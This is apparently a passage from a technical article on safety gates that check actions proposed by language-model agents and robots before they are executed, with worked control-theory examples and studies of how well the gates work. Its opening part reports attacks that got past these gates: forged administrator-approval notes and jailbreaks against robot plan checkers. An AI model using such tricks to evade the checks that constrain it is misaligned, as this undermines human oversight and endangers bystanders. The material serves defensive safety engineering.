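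Ray's measurements on software agents also show that missing few malicious instructions can mean blocking most harmless ones. Twenty-three language models judged 132 instructions, 35 of them malicious. When calibrated to miss at most 10% of the malicious ones, one of the better judges missed 1% and blocked 78% of the harmless ones. At a target of 5%, the calibration method made every judge block everything, because it had only half of the 35 malicious instructions to work with, too few to certify a 5% miss rate for any judge, however good. Adding a short note that claimed an administrator's approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested.

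In live runs, the stricter of two gates reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes. But it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. A few attacks succeeded only when the gate was present, because a refusal changes what the agent tries next. Error rates measured on a fixed list of actions therefore don't reliably predict how a gate will perform in use.

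A gate with a classifier can enforce "never do what the classifier flags" as a hard constraint, but "never hand a child a knife" remains a soft constraint because the classifier may miss some cases.

### Turning rules into checks on a robot's plan

Several gates for robots run by language models are designed to separate enforcement from the model's fallible judgement. They translate rules from ordinary language into linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about sequences, such as "never enter region 2" or "do not open the door until the alarm is off". A program can then check plans against the formulas. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), the Safety Chip checks each action as the agent proposes it, while LogicGuard reviews completed runs and writes new rules from the mistakes it finds. LogicGuard also removes rules that trigger too often. This seems risky,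 since a rule may trigger often because the agent keeps proposing something dangerous. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a gate that checks each action against the recent history and the present scene, and can then block it or call for a new plan.

RoboGuard, the two-stage system of Ravichandran and colleagues, checks whole plans. It uses three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The robot builds a map of regions and objects as it works. RoboGuard's shielded language model reasons step by step to apply each rule to the map and writes a formula in terms of actions the robot can take, such as going to a particular region. RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between states as it reads the plan's actions one by one. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the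 robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that satisfies the safety formulas.

In one trial of RoboGuard, researchers told a wheeled robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from them.

The main simulation tests covered seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. Each behaviour was requested in ten phrasings in each of three environments, giving 210 trials per type of attack. Attacks prepared without access to RoboGuard succeeded less than 3% of the time, but attackers who could see its internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. RoboGuard did not prevent any of the safe tasks. On the real robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests,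 although by the rule of three this is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9%.

Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to the formulas the language model writes. In some cases the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In a separate comparison, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. The system therefore still depends on the judgement of a fallible model, but the mistakes now occur when the model writes the formulas.

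RoboGuard did much worse in an independent test. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked simulated household robots with 300 unsafe instructions involving dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. RoboGuard did not intervene in 82% of the unsafe episodes. Harm occurred in 23.9% of episodes, compared with 47.7% without any gate, but interventions in 18% of episodes cannot fully explain that drop. The two studies' results probably differ partly because they tested different hazards. RoboGuard's own tests used a few behaviours that its three rules plainly cover, whereas household accidents depend on details such as what is inside a microwave.

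The formal part of these systems is still valuable because it confines mistakes to a place where people can look for them. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that a related system, which builds its plans directly from formulas, guarantees correctness only relative to the translated instruction, the matching of its words to real objects, and the model of the robot's actions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a formally valid plan can miss the user's intended meaning when its assumptions about the surroundings are wrong. Schneider had noticed the same difficulty with rules that people write by hand. A ban on sending messages works only if the definition of "send" covers every way a message can leave the computer. Similarly, a ban on a robot going to the nursery may not cover pushing a trolley into it.

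Checking a plan beforehand also does not protect against errors during its execution. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, a RoboGuard-style filter detected none of the drift that occurred while plans were running.

### Hazards nobody wrote down

*SafeStage* (2026) describes a robot told to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is resting against the can. The robot can follow the instruction exactly and leave the bottle without support, which the paper calls "unsafe success". Few people would think to cover this case when writing rules for a kitchen robot.

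A gate cannot block an action because of a hazard that its rules don't cover and its classifier doesn't recognise. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) write in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* that checking against constraints catches what engineers thought of and is "structurally blind to everything else". Their system, SafeGate, is designed to narrow this gap by searching for hazards before each task. A language model examines the task, the surroundings and the user in turn for risks of physical, psychological, operational and consequential harm. SafeGate then matches the hazards it finds to a library of human-written templates, which supply conditions that must always hold, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions for stopping immediately.

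SafeGate rejects a task if it finds a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. If it finds a hazard with no template, it defers the task until a person adds one. This is a sensible way to handle hazards that the system can detect but not yet control. It doesn't protect against hazards that the language model misses, because SafeGate authorises a task by default when it finds no reason to reject or defer it.

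Designers can instead have the gate admit only listed actions in listed conditions. A warehouse operator could limit its robots to certain aisles, speeds and loads. This prevents many unforeseen situations but also makes a capable agent much less useful. Even then, a permitted action can cause harm in a way nobody considered. For example, a robot that brakes hard to avoid a person could throw its load onto them.

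The other remedy is to search more thoroughly for hazards before deployment, as STPA does, but the search has no clear stopping point. Hobbs and colleagues describe the detailed tables for the Have Leash flight test as work in progress from a multi-year effort, even though the test involves only two aircraft, in daylight and good weather, with no adversary and a pilot ready to take over. A robot in a family kitchen would need a much longer list of hazards.

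## How does a gate decide whether an action is safe?

In each cycle, the gate has only a few milliseconds to check whether the machine could still avoid every state the rules forbid after taking the proposed action. Engineers have several methods for this, and the example of the warehouse robot driving straight at a stationary person is simple enough to work through most of them by hand.

### The constraint set and the safe set

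The robot is at distance d from the person, moves towards them at speed v, and can brake at up to a = 2 m/s². The constraint set contains every state with d ≥ 0, whatever the speed. An emergency stop from speed v takes v²/(2a) metres, so the safe set contains only the states with v²/(2a) ≤ d. At a distance of 1 metre, the robot is safe up to 2 m/s.

Hobbs and colleagues also call the safe set by its mathematical name, the viability kernel. Its size depends on what the machine can do. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, the highest safe speed at 1 metre falls from 2 to 1.41 m/s. If the robot can also swerve, it may be safe in some states where braking alone would fail.

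Few machines have a safe set with a simple formula, so most gates use a smaller set of states from which engineers can show that one particular fallback keeps the machine safe. The machine stays safe, but the gate refuses some harmless actions. Hsu and colleagues point out that it is usually easy to find a set that keeps the machine safe, but much harder to find one that also lets it do useful work. For example, a robot standing still in an empty aisle can stay safe forever by never moving.

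### Looking one step ahead

The switching gate of the Simplex architecture admits an action only if the fallback would still succeed one control cycle later.

Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and the agent requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² for a cycle of 0.1 seconds. During the cycle the robot would travel 0.155 metres and reach 1.6 m/s, and an emergency stop from that speed takes 0.64 metres. If the robot starts 1 metre from the person, it will have 0.845 metres left to stop, so the gate admits the action. If it starts at 0.7 metres, it would have only 0.545 metres left and would hit the person at about 0.6 m/s even with emergency braking. The gate therefore rejects the action and brakes immediately, which is still safe because a stop from 1.5 m/s takes only 0.56 metres.

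For machines without a stopping-distance formula, the gate can simulate the fallback step by step. Because the simulation has to end at some point, the gate needs a condition on the final state as well as on the states along the way. If the gate simulated only 0.4 seconds of braking in the 0.7-metre case, it would find no collision, because the robot would still be 6.5 centimetres from the person. But the robot would still be moving at 0.8 m/s and would need another 16 centimetres to stop.

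The gate must also check a terminal condition, which requires the simulation to end in a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely. A ground robot can meet it by standing still, clear of people. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling path clear of obstacles. For a spacecraft near another one, they suggest an orbit that keeps the two apart. Engineers can make up for a small set of terminal states by simulating further ahead, but predictions become less accurate as they extend further into the future.

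Simulation works well when the surroundings change, because engineers only have to update the model. Hsu and colleagues prove that it can work even in a building the robot has not mapped, provided that nothing there moves and the robot never mistakes occupied space for free space. The gate blocks any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space it has seen to be free. At a blind corner, for example, the robot has to slow down until it can see what is around the corner.

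If the gate checks each plan the fallback produces, the fallback does not have to be trusted in advance. When a new plan fails the check, the machine can follow the last plan that passed. Hobbs and colleagues note that even a neural network can therefore generate the fallback's plans.

A single simulation is reliable only if the model is exact. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single predicted path with a sequence of boxes. Each box contains every state the spacecraft could be in at that time, given any disturbance within stated bounds. The gate admits an action only if all the boxes satisfy the constraint and the last one lies within the terminal set. To save time, the gate computes the boxes by simulating one larger system that tracks a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The researchers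 tested the gate on a laboratory spacecraft platform that had to keep pointing within a permitted angle. A person with a joystick acted as the agent. Each check took about 1 millisecond, and the platform updated its commands about every 100 milliseconds.

A switching gate either admits the action or hands control to the fallback. In the 0.7-metre case, braking at about 0.16 m/s² during the next cycle would be enough to keep an emergency stop possible, but the fallback brakes at the full 2 m/s².

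### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets the gate correct an action by degrees. It is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the set to be protected, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the robot, a suitable choice is

h = d − v²/(2a),

which is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. At 1 metre and 1.5 m/s, h is 0.4375 metres.

The gate limits how quickly this gap may shrink. It admits only commands for which

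dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number, in units of one per second, that engineers choose. As long as the condition holds, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), so a gap that starts positive never becomes negative.

To turn the condition into a limit on the command, write u for the robot's acceleration, with braking negative. The distance d shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so

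dh/dt = −v − vu/a = −v(1 + u/a).

Substituting this into the condition and rearranging gives, for a robot moving forwards,

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

With γ = 1 per second, the limit at 1 metre and 1.5 m/s is 2 × (0.4375/1.5 − 1), or about −1.42 m/s², so the gate replaces the requested acceleration of 1 m/s² with fairly hard braking. With γ = 5, the limit is about +0.92 m/s², so the gate only reduces the request to 0.92. Inside the safe set, full braking makes dh/dt zero, which satisfies the condition, so the gate always has at least one command it can send.

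The same method works for any machine whose motion has the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u may now be a list of commands. In each cycle the gate solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_agent‖² over the available commands u, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x).

Here u_agent is the agent's proposal and ∇h is the gradient of h, which measures how h changes with each state variable. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, and computers solve small ones very quickly. For the warehouse robot, the solution is the smaller of the agent's request and the limit above.

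A small γ makes the gate intervene early and gently, while a large γ lets the robot come closer before it has to brake hard. The robot can keep driving at 1.5 m/s until it is 2.06 metres from the person with γ = 1, 0.86 metres with γ = 5, and 0.71 metres with the switching gate. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated four gates on the same simple vehicle, the two that used barrier conditions were also slightly more conservative than the two that switched.

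γ also has an upper limit, because a computer holds each command for a whole cycle. Hsu and colleagues require γ to be less than one divided by the cycle time, which is 10 per second for the robot. Even then, the continuous-time formula is not exact. If the robot accelerates at 0.92 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, its gap falls to 0.212 metres, although the formula with γ = 5 promises at least 0.265. The robot is still safe, but a proof for the real controller has to include this error. According to Hsu and colleagues, practical gates usually enforce a slightly stricter condition to cover it.

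The hardest part is finding a valid h. The obvious choice for the robot, h = d, doesn't work because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the command u, so the condition places no limit on acceleration. Llanes, Abate and Coogan describe a worse case in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*. A hovering drone must tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so a barrier function based only on its position gives the gate no useful condition during hover, even when differentiated twice.

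One solution for drones combines a barrier condition with a look-ahead test. The barrier function measures how far inside a known safe region the drone would end up if it followed the fallback under the worst disturbance within the bounds. The gate only needs to keep the fallback available, so the fallback may never have to run. For two drones with eight state variables between them, a small computer on each drone computed the possible future states in under 5 milliseconds and solved the optimisation in under 1 millisecond, and the gate updated its commands 100 times a second.

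Adding constraints can also leave the quadratic program with no solution, because two barrier conditions may each allow some commands but have none in common. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists this among the open problems of barrier methods. Another is deadlock, in which the gate keeps the machine safe but prevents it from making any progress.

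### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe set directly, so engineers don't have to guess a barrier function. They supply a model of the machine, the limits of its actuators, bounds on the disturbances and a function g(x) that is negative in forbidden states. For the robot, g is the distance d. The method then treats safety as a game in which controls are chosen to keep g high and disturbances are chosen to push it down.

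The result is a value V(x), the lowest g that the machine will ever reach from state x if both sides play as well as possible. If V(x) is at least zero, the machine can stay safe from x, and otherwise the worst disturbance can force a failure. Hsu and colleagues give the calculation in discrete time. It starts at the end of a long horizon, where V equals g, and works backwards:

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V_(k+1)(F(x, u, w)) }.

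F predicts the next state from the current state x, the command u and the disturbance w. A state's value is the smaller of its own margin and the best value the machine can guarantee at the next step. The computer repeats the calculation for every point on a grid of states until the values stop changing.

Without disturbances, the warehouse robot's best control is full braking, and its lowest future distance is d − v²/(2a). This is the h from the barrier example, so h already described the whole safe set. More generally, engineers can use V as a barrier function whenever it is smooth enough, and get gradual corrections.

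The simplest gate built on V admits an action if V will still be at least zero at the next step under the worst disturbance. Otherwise, it applies the best control found in the calculation. Apart from the grid's numerical error, no gate with the same model and worst-case guarantee could allow more actions. Hsu and colleagues call this gate the least restrictive filter.

The size of the grid limits this method. With 100 points for each state variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁸ points. In 2023 Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. Engineers usually computed V in advance, which took minutes or hours, and the machine then looked up the stored values.

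Computers can now solve small reachability problems while a robot is moving. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a standard three-variable pursuit problem 112 times a second on a workstation graphics processor, and a four-variable one 61 times a second. On an embedded computer of the kind a robot could carry, the three-variable problem ran 66 times a second on a coarser grid. A robot that detects a slippery floor can therefore compute a new safe set instead of relying on one that assumed dry concrete.

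Faster computers make it possible to add only a few variables. The four-variable grid had 31 points per variable, or about a million points, and took 16 milliseconds to solve. Two more variables would multiply the number of points by 961, so at the same speed per point each solution would take at least 15 seconds.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter searches for a new escape plan in every control cycle. It uses the methods of model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The filter looks for a sequence of N commands, u₀ to u_(N−1), that solves this problem:

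minimise ‖u₀ − u_agent‖², subject to every predicted state lying in the constraint set and the last one lying in the terminal set.

Only the first command in the sequence has to resemble the agent's proposal. The rest are there to check that the machine could still reach safety afterwards. When the warehouse robot is 0.7 metres from the person and moving at 1.5 m/s, the filter replaces the requested acceleration with braking at about 0.16 m/s². The robot doesn't need to brake harder yet, because full braking from the next cycle would still stop it in time.

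If the filter finds a plan once and the model is exact, a plan will always exist, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility. After the machine carries out the first command, the rest of the old plan still leads to the terminal set, where the machine can stay for one more step. If the solver fails or runs out of time, the machine can carry on with the old plan.

Disturbances push the real machine away from its plan, and the range of possible states grows with every step. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a second controller that steers the machine back towards the planned path, which keeps the possible states within a tube around it. The filter keeps the whole tube clear of forbidden states, so it refuses more actions when the tube is wider.

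If the terminal set contains only stopped states, the robot must be able to stop within the planning horizon, so a short horizon forces it to drive slowly. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that engineers can reduce this conservatism by including moving states from which a safe continuation exists. Finding those states again requires computing a safe set, although an approximation is enough.

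The main drawback is computing time, since the filter has to solve an optimisation problem over many steps before the next command is due. If the machine's motion is nonlinear, the solver may also fail to find a plan when one exists. In simulations of an emergency manoeuvre, *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) reports that computing the escape took 1.71 milliseconds on average, but one of the 423 calculations exceeded the 5-millisecond limit. A real gate would need a safe fallback for that cycle, such as continuing the previous plan.

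A neural network can do much of the search for a plan. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a network proposes a plan and a filter checks it, which takes 0.32 to 0.46 milliseconds per decision, compared with an average of 12 to 35 milliseconds for solving the full optimisation. Without the filter, the learned policies violated constraints in 0.6% to 7% of episodes. The filter eliminated these violations when the simulated machine behaved as the model predicted.

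Engineers can also combine prediction with a barrier function. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) tested this on a temperature-control problem. A filter that planned 40 steps ahead brought temperatures closer to their target than a standard barrier filter, which doesn't plan ahead, and both kept the system safe. An approximate version of the predictive filter performed about as well in a tenth to a hundredth of the computing time.

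### Shields for discrete systems

Shields like those of Alshiekh and colleagues apply to systems that engineers can describe with a finite number of states and actions. These shields can enforce rules about positions and also rules about sequences, such as "do not open the door until the alarm is off".

To use the warehouse robot as an example, we divide the aisle into cells and time into steps. The robot's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step it can speed up by one, slow down by one or keep its speed, and it then moves at the new speed. It must never reach the person's cell.

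The computer first marks every state in which the robot has reached the person. It then marks every state in which all available actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more:

1. The first pass marks speeds 2 and 3 at a distance of one cell, and speed 3 at two cells. Even if the robot brakes, it will reach the person in the next step.
2. The second pass marks speed 3 at three cells. Braking would take the robot to speed 2 at one cell, which the first pass marked.
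3. The third pass finds nothing new, so the unmarked states are the safe set.

While the robot is running, the shield blocks any action that leads to a marked state. For example, if the robot has five cells left and is moving at speed 2, the shield blocks it from speeding up, because that would put it at speed 3 with two cells left. The shield allows the robot to keep its speed or slow down.

If the person can move, the computer must also mark any state where, whatever the robot does, the person could respond in a way that leads to a marked state. For a rule about sequences, the computer must also track how far the sequence has progressed, which multiplies the number of states. The alarm rule needs only two values to track this, but many such rules can make the model very large.

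This is the same backward calculation as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, except that each state gets a yes or no instead of a number. The shield's guarantee is exact for the finite model, and within that model it blocks only actions that lead to a marked state. The guarantee applies to the real robot only if the model allows for everything the robot and its surroundings can do. Engineers can ensure this by rounding distances down and speeds up, but the shield then blocks extra actions when the cells are large. Kushwaha and Biron see the need for prior knowledge of the robot and its surroundings as the main drawback of shields.

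### How the methods compare

The table shows the command each gate sends to the warehouse robot when it is moving at 1.5 m/s and the agent requests an acceleration of 1 m/s². Negative numbers mean braking. The control cycle is 0.1 seconds, and there are no disturbances.

| Gate | Command at 1 m (m/s²) | Command at 0.7 m (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead test with a switch | +1.00 | −2.00 |
| Reachability with a switch | +1.00 | −2.00 |
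| Barrier function, γ = 5 per second | +0.92 | −1.08 |
| Barrier function, γ = 1 per second | −1.42 | −1.82 |
| Predictive filter | +1.00 | −0.16 |

At 0.7 metres, the predictive filter changes the agent's request least, but it leaves the robot on the edge of the safe set. The robot will have to brake at the full 2 m/s² in the next cycle, and if the brakes are even slightly weaker than the model assumes, it will hit the person. The barrier filter with γ = 5 interferes more but leaves some spare distance. The gate that interferes least in the current cycle is therefore not always the best choice.

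On more complicated machines, the differences in what engineers must supply and what the computer must calculate become more important.

| Method | What engineers supply | Calculation in each cycle | Effect of more state variables | Common causes of needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead test | Model, fallback, terminal set | One simulation, or bounds on all possible paths | Moderate increase in computing time | Weak fallback, small terminal set |
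| Barrier function | Model, valid function h | Small quadratic program | Still fast to run, but h is much harder to find | Small protected set, low γ |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Model, bounds on controls and disturbances | Usually a lookup of stored values | Exponential growth of the grid | Overly pessimistic disturbance bounds |
| Predictive filter | Model, terminal set | Optimisation over many steps | Moderate increase, with more risk of solver failure | Short horizon, small terminal set, wide tube |
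| Shield | Finite model, formal rule | Lookup of allowed actions | Exponential growth in the number of states | Large cells |

Despite these differences, Hsu and colleagues show that one theorem covers a broad class of gates, including all the continuous ones in the table. The theorem has two conditions. First, the gate's test approves an action only if the fallback can keep the machine safe afterwards. Second, whenever the fallback's own action passes the test, the gate sends a command that passes. If both hold, a machine that starts in an approved state stays safe whatever the agent proposes. Even a barrier filter fits this pattern. Its implicit fallback is the command that increases h fastest, which for the warehouse robot is full braking.

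The choice therefore depends mostly on the machine. For a vehicle that can stop, the look-ahead test is a strong choice because it needs little more than a model of braking. Reachability is a good option for systems with up to about four variables, because it gives them the largest safe set with little computation. Predictive filters suit machines that have no single good fallback, provided they have a fast enough computer.

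### Robots with many joints

A humanoid with 29 joints has at least 58 state variables, far too many for a grid. The gate can instead use a simpler description of the robot. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) filters only three commands: the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning. A separate walking controller moves the joints, so the filter's decisions are only useful if that controller follows them closely.

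*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies a barrier filter to the geometry of the robot's movement and allows for differences between this simple model and the full dynamics. The researchers ran it on a real humanoid with 33 joints, with a control loop running 2,000 times a second. They tested balancing on one leg, keeping the hands within a permitted area and avoiding obstacles while a person operated the robot remotely.

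Robot arms pose a further problem because any point on the arm might hit something. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) proves that checking a finite set of points on the arm's surface protects the whole arm if every obstacle is enlarged by the spacing between the points. The proof, like those for other barrier filters, assumes that the obstacles' locations are known. According to a comparison in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), one recent humanoid filter relied on a headset to locate obstacles, and another assumed the shape of the surroundings was already known.

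Another approach is to train a neural network to approximate the reachability value V, which avoids the grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate values on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. For small racing cars, they also trained a network that takes more than 16,000 sensor readings as input.

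In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter for a 29-joint humanoid without giving it a model of the robot's dynamics. One network estimates the worst harm that will follow from an action, assuming the robot then does its best to avoid harm. A second network changes the agent's action as little as possible while keeping that estimate within a limit. In a simulated task of walking while avoiding a protected area, the robot had a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter.

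A rate of 99.95% is impressive for such a complicated machine, but it still leaves about one failure in 2,000. Zhang and colleagues say that the learned estimate is not a formal certificate, because the network is an approximation and training gives less weight to the distant future. The filter also learned from states that the robot visited in training, so a new agent might take the robot into states where the estimate is poor. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists no built-in safety guarantee for learning methods that do not use a model.

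Tests on real hardware also give reason for caution. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) combined a learned safety value with predictive control on a seven-joint arm carrying a load. The combination had a safety rate of 80%, compared with 40% for a filter that used the safety value separately and 30% for ordinary predictive control.

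Researchers are trying to make the learned values more dependable. *ConDR* (2026) trains its network to overestimate the unsafe set, so that errors are more likely to cause a false alarm than a missed danger. Training encourages this overestimate but cannot guarantee it at every state. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes the same problem for learned barrier functions. Training usually enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states, so the condition may fail between them and the network needs verification afterwards.

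Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use random samples to check which states are safe. They first certify a cautious version of the learned safe set, with a stated probability of error. While the machine is running, a second check looks more closely at nearby states that the first one excluded and restores those that pass. This raised success rates in simulated drone races. The guarantee is still probabilistic, so it is not a hard constraint.

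Hsu and colleagues describe a way to use a learned controller without having to trust it. The controller only provides a fallback, and the gate allows the agent's action only if that fallback keeps the machine safe in simulation under every disturbance within the assumed bounds. If the controller is bad, the gate will block more actions, but the machine stays safe as long as the simulation model and the bounds are right. For a humanoid, simulating all those disturbances within a few milliseconds is very difficult, and the bounds have to cover every slip, push and uneven step.

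## What happens when the gate refuses an action?

A machine that is moving when the gate refuses an action does not stop at once. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres in the next second, so the safety of a refusal depends on the fallback that follows it. Some machines can easily reach a state where they can stay safe indefinitely, as the look-ahead test requires, but this is difficult for others.

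### Stopping, circling and orbiting

A wheeled robot can brake and stay put, but it matters where it stops. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit can endanger people, and so can a car that stops on a level crossing. Moving somewhere safer first avoids this, but it takes longer and relies on steering and cameras that may have failed.

A fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear airspace, but its fuel eventually runs out. A pilot or an automatic system such as Garmin Autoland has to land it before then.

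A spacecraft can follow a safe path around another one without using fuel. Hobbs and colleagues calculate such paths for the case where the other craft is in a circular orbit. Write x for the first craft's height above the other, y for its distance ahead along the orbit, and n for 2π divided by the orbital period. If the craft shuts off its engines when

dx/dt = (n/2)y and dy/dt = −2nx,

it drifts around the other craft along the ellipse x² + y²/4 = b², and never comes closer than b. For a 90-minute orbit and a craft 100 metres above its neighbour, the right speed is about 0.23 m/s backwards. An error of one millimetre per second would shift the ellipse by about 16 metres per orbit. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a controller that steers the craft back towards the safe orbits, because even a tiny disturbance pushes it off them.

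### Industrial robots in the middle of a task

Stopping a factory robot halfway through a task may create a new danger. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define approved exit states for when a robot loses its authorisation to continue. Suppose a robot arm is lowering a heavy part into a press when its authorisation expires. Freezing would leave the part hanging, so the approved exit might be to finish lowering it and then stop.

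Gill-Lakhowal separates withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard, since an action can be safe and still be unauthorised. Some exits (ways to end an action) may already be defined in PackML, a common set of machine states for packaging lines, in the batch-production standard ISA-88, or in the positions that valves take when they lose power. Engineers still need to check that these cover the whole task. Gill-Lakhowal's test withdraws authorisation at random points and compares the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. By the rule of three, if 300 random withdrawals produced no wrong exits, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of withdrawals go wrong. They should also record how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuators, who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had throughout the action.

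### Robots that fall without power

A walking robot balances by constantly moving its joints, so an emergency stop that cuts the power can make it fall. Even if brakes lock every joint, the robot can tip over like a pole. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a lean of 2 degrees grows to 10 degrees in about 0.7 seconds. A 60-kilogram robot falling from that height releases up to about 530 joules, nearly eight times the energy of a wheeled robot of the same weight moving at 1.5 m/s.

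A humanoid therefore needs power to stop safely. It may have to take a step or two to regain its balance, then kneel or sit down, and only then cut the power. Its gate has to check both that the robot can avoid hitting anyone and that it can still get into a kneeling or sitting position. Gill-Lakhowal's random interruptions would be a useful test here too, because a robot with one foot in the air has to stop differently from one standing on both feet. If a knee motor or the battery fails, the robot may fall whatever the software does, and the only remaining protection is to keep people away from where it could fall.

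*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, identifies control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls as a recent research trend. These methods may be needed soon, because Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months, before the standards for them are ready.

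### Giving control back to the agent

After the fallback takes over, the gate needs a rule for when to return control to the agent. An unlatched gate does so as soon as the agent's proposals pass the check again, while a latched gate keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds.

Suppose the warehouse robot is 0.7 metres from the person and moving at 1.5 m/s, and its agent always requests an acceleration of 1 m/s². An unlatched switching gate brakes for four control cycles, lets the agent accelerate for one, and then brakes for four more. After 0.9 seconds the robot is standing 2.5 centimetres from the person, and in the next cycle the gate lets it creep forward again. With a latch, the robot stops once and stays 14 centimetres away.

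Hobbs and colleagues call this rapid switching "chatter" and warn that it can wear out actuators and make interventions unpleasantly abrupt for passengers. One remedy is hysteresis, in which the gate requires a larger safety margin to return control to the agent than to let the agent keep it.

A latched gate keeps the fallback in control until a release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular configuration, or a human operator assessing the problem. The F-16's ground-collision system continues its recovery maneuver until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. A fixed time seems the weakest of these conditions, because the hazard may still be there when the time is up.

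The agent should not be able to send the reset command that releases the latch, because it could then undo every takeover. An F-16 pilot can interrupt a recovery and even switch the system off, which is reasonable because the pilot is trained and their own life is at stake. A warehouse supervisor who rushes a reset because deliveries are late would be risking someone else's life, so the operator has good reason to require an aisle check before any reset.

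### When refusals repeat or the fallback fails

Repeated refusals may mean that the agent is bad, that a sensor is faulty, or that the machine has left its operating domain. Unlimited retries don't fix any of these problems, and each refusal is another chance for the fallback to fail. Designers can set a limit on refusals, after which the machine makes a latched stop that only a person can release. Hobbs and colleagues measure how long the fallback is in control to compare gates, and the same measurement could trigger the stop.

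The fallback also needs monitoring. Software can check for missing "heartbeat" signals from components and for sensor values outside a reasonable range. The F-16 system does not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a navigation error could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. The pilot can still fly the aircraft, but a driverless machine needs another fallback that depends on less equipment.

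Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, had a series of such fallbacks. The engineering firm Exponent describes them in an analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned after a serious crash and released with a law firm's report.

| State | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Harmless fault | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| DS2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
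| DS3 | Fault that threatens the ability to drive | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually to a stop while steering away from places such as intersections |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the current lane |

From DS3 to DS5, the response demands less of the car but may leave it in a more dangerous place.

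### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise's cars also had a procedure for responding to collisions. In the crash of 2 October 2023, this procedure served as a fallback and failed badly, although no gate had refused an agent's action.

A human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

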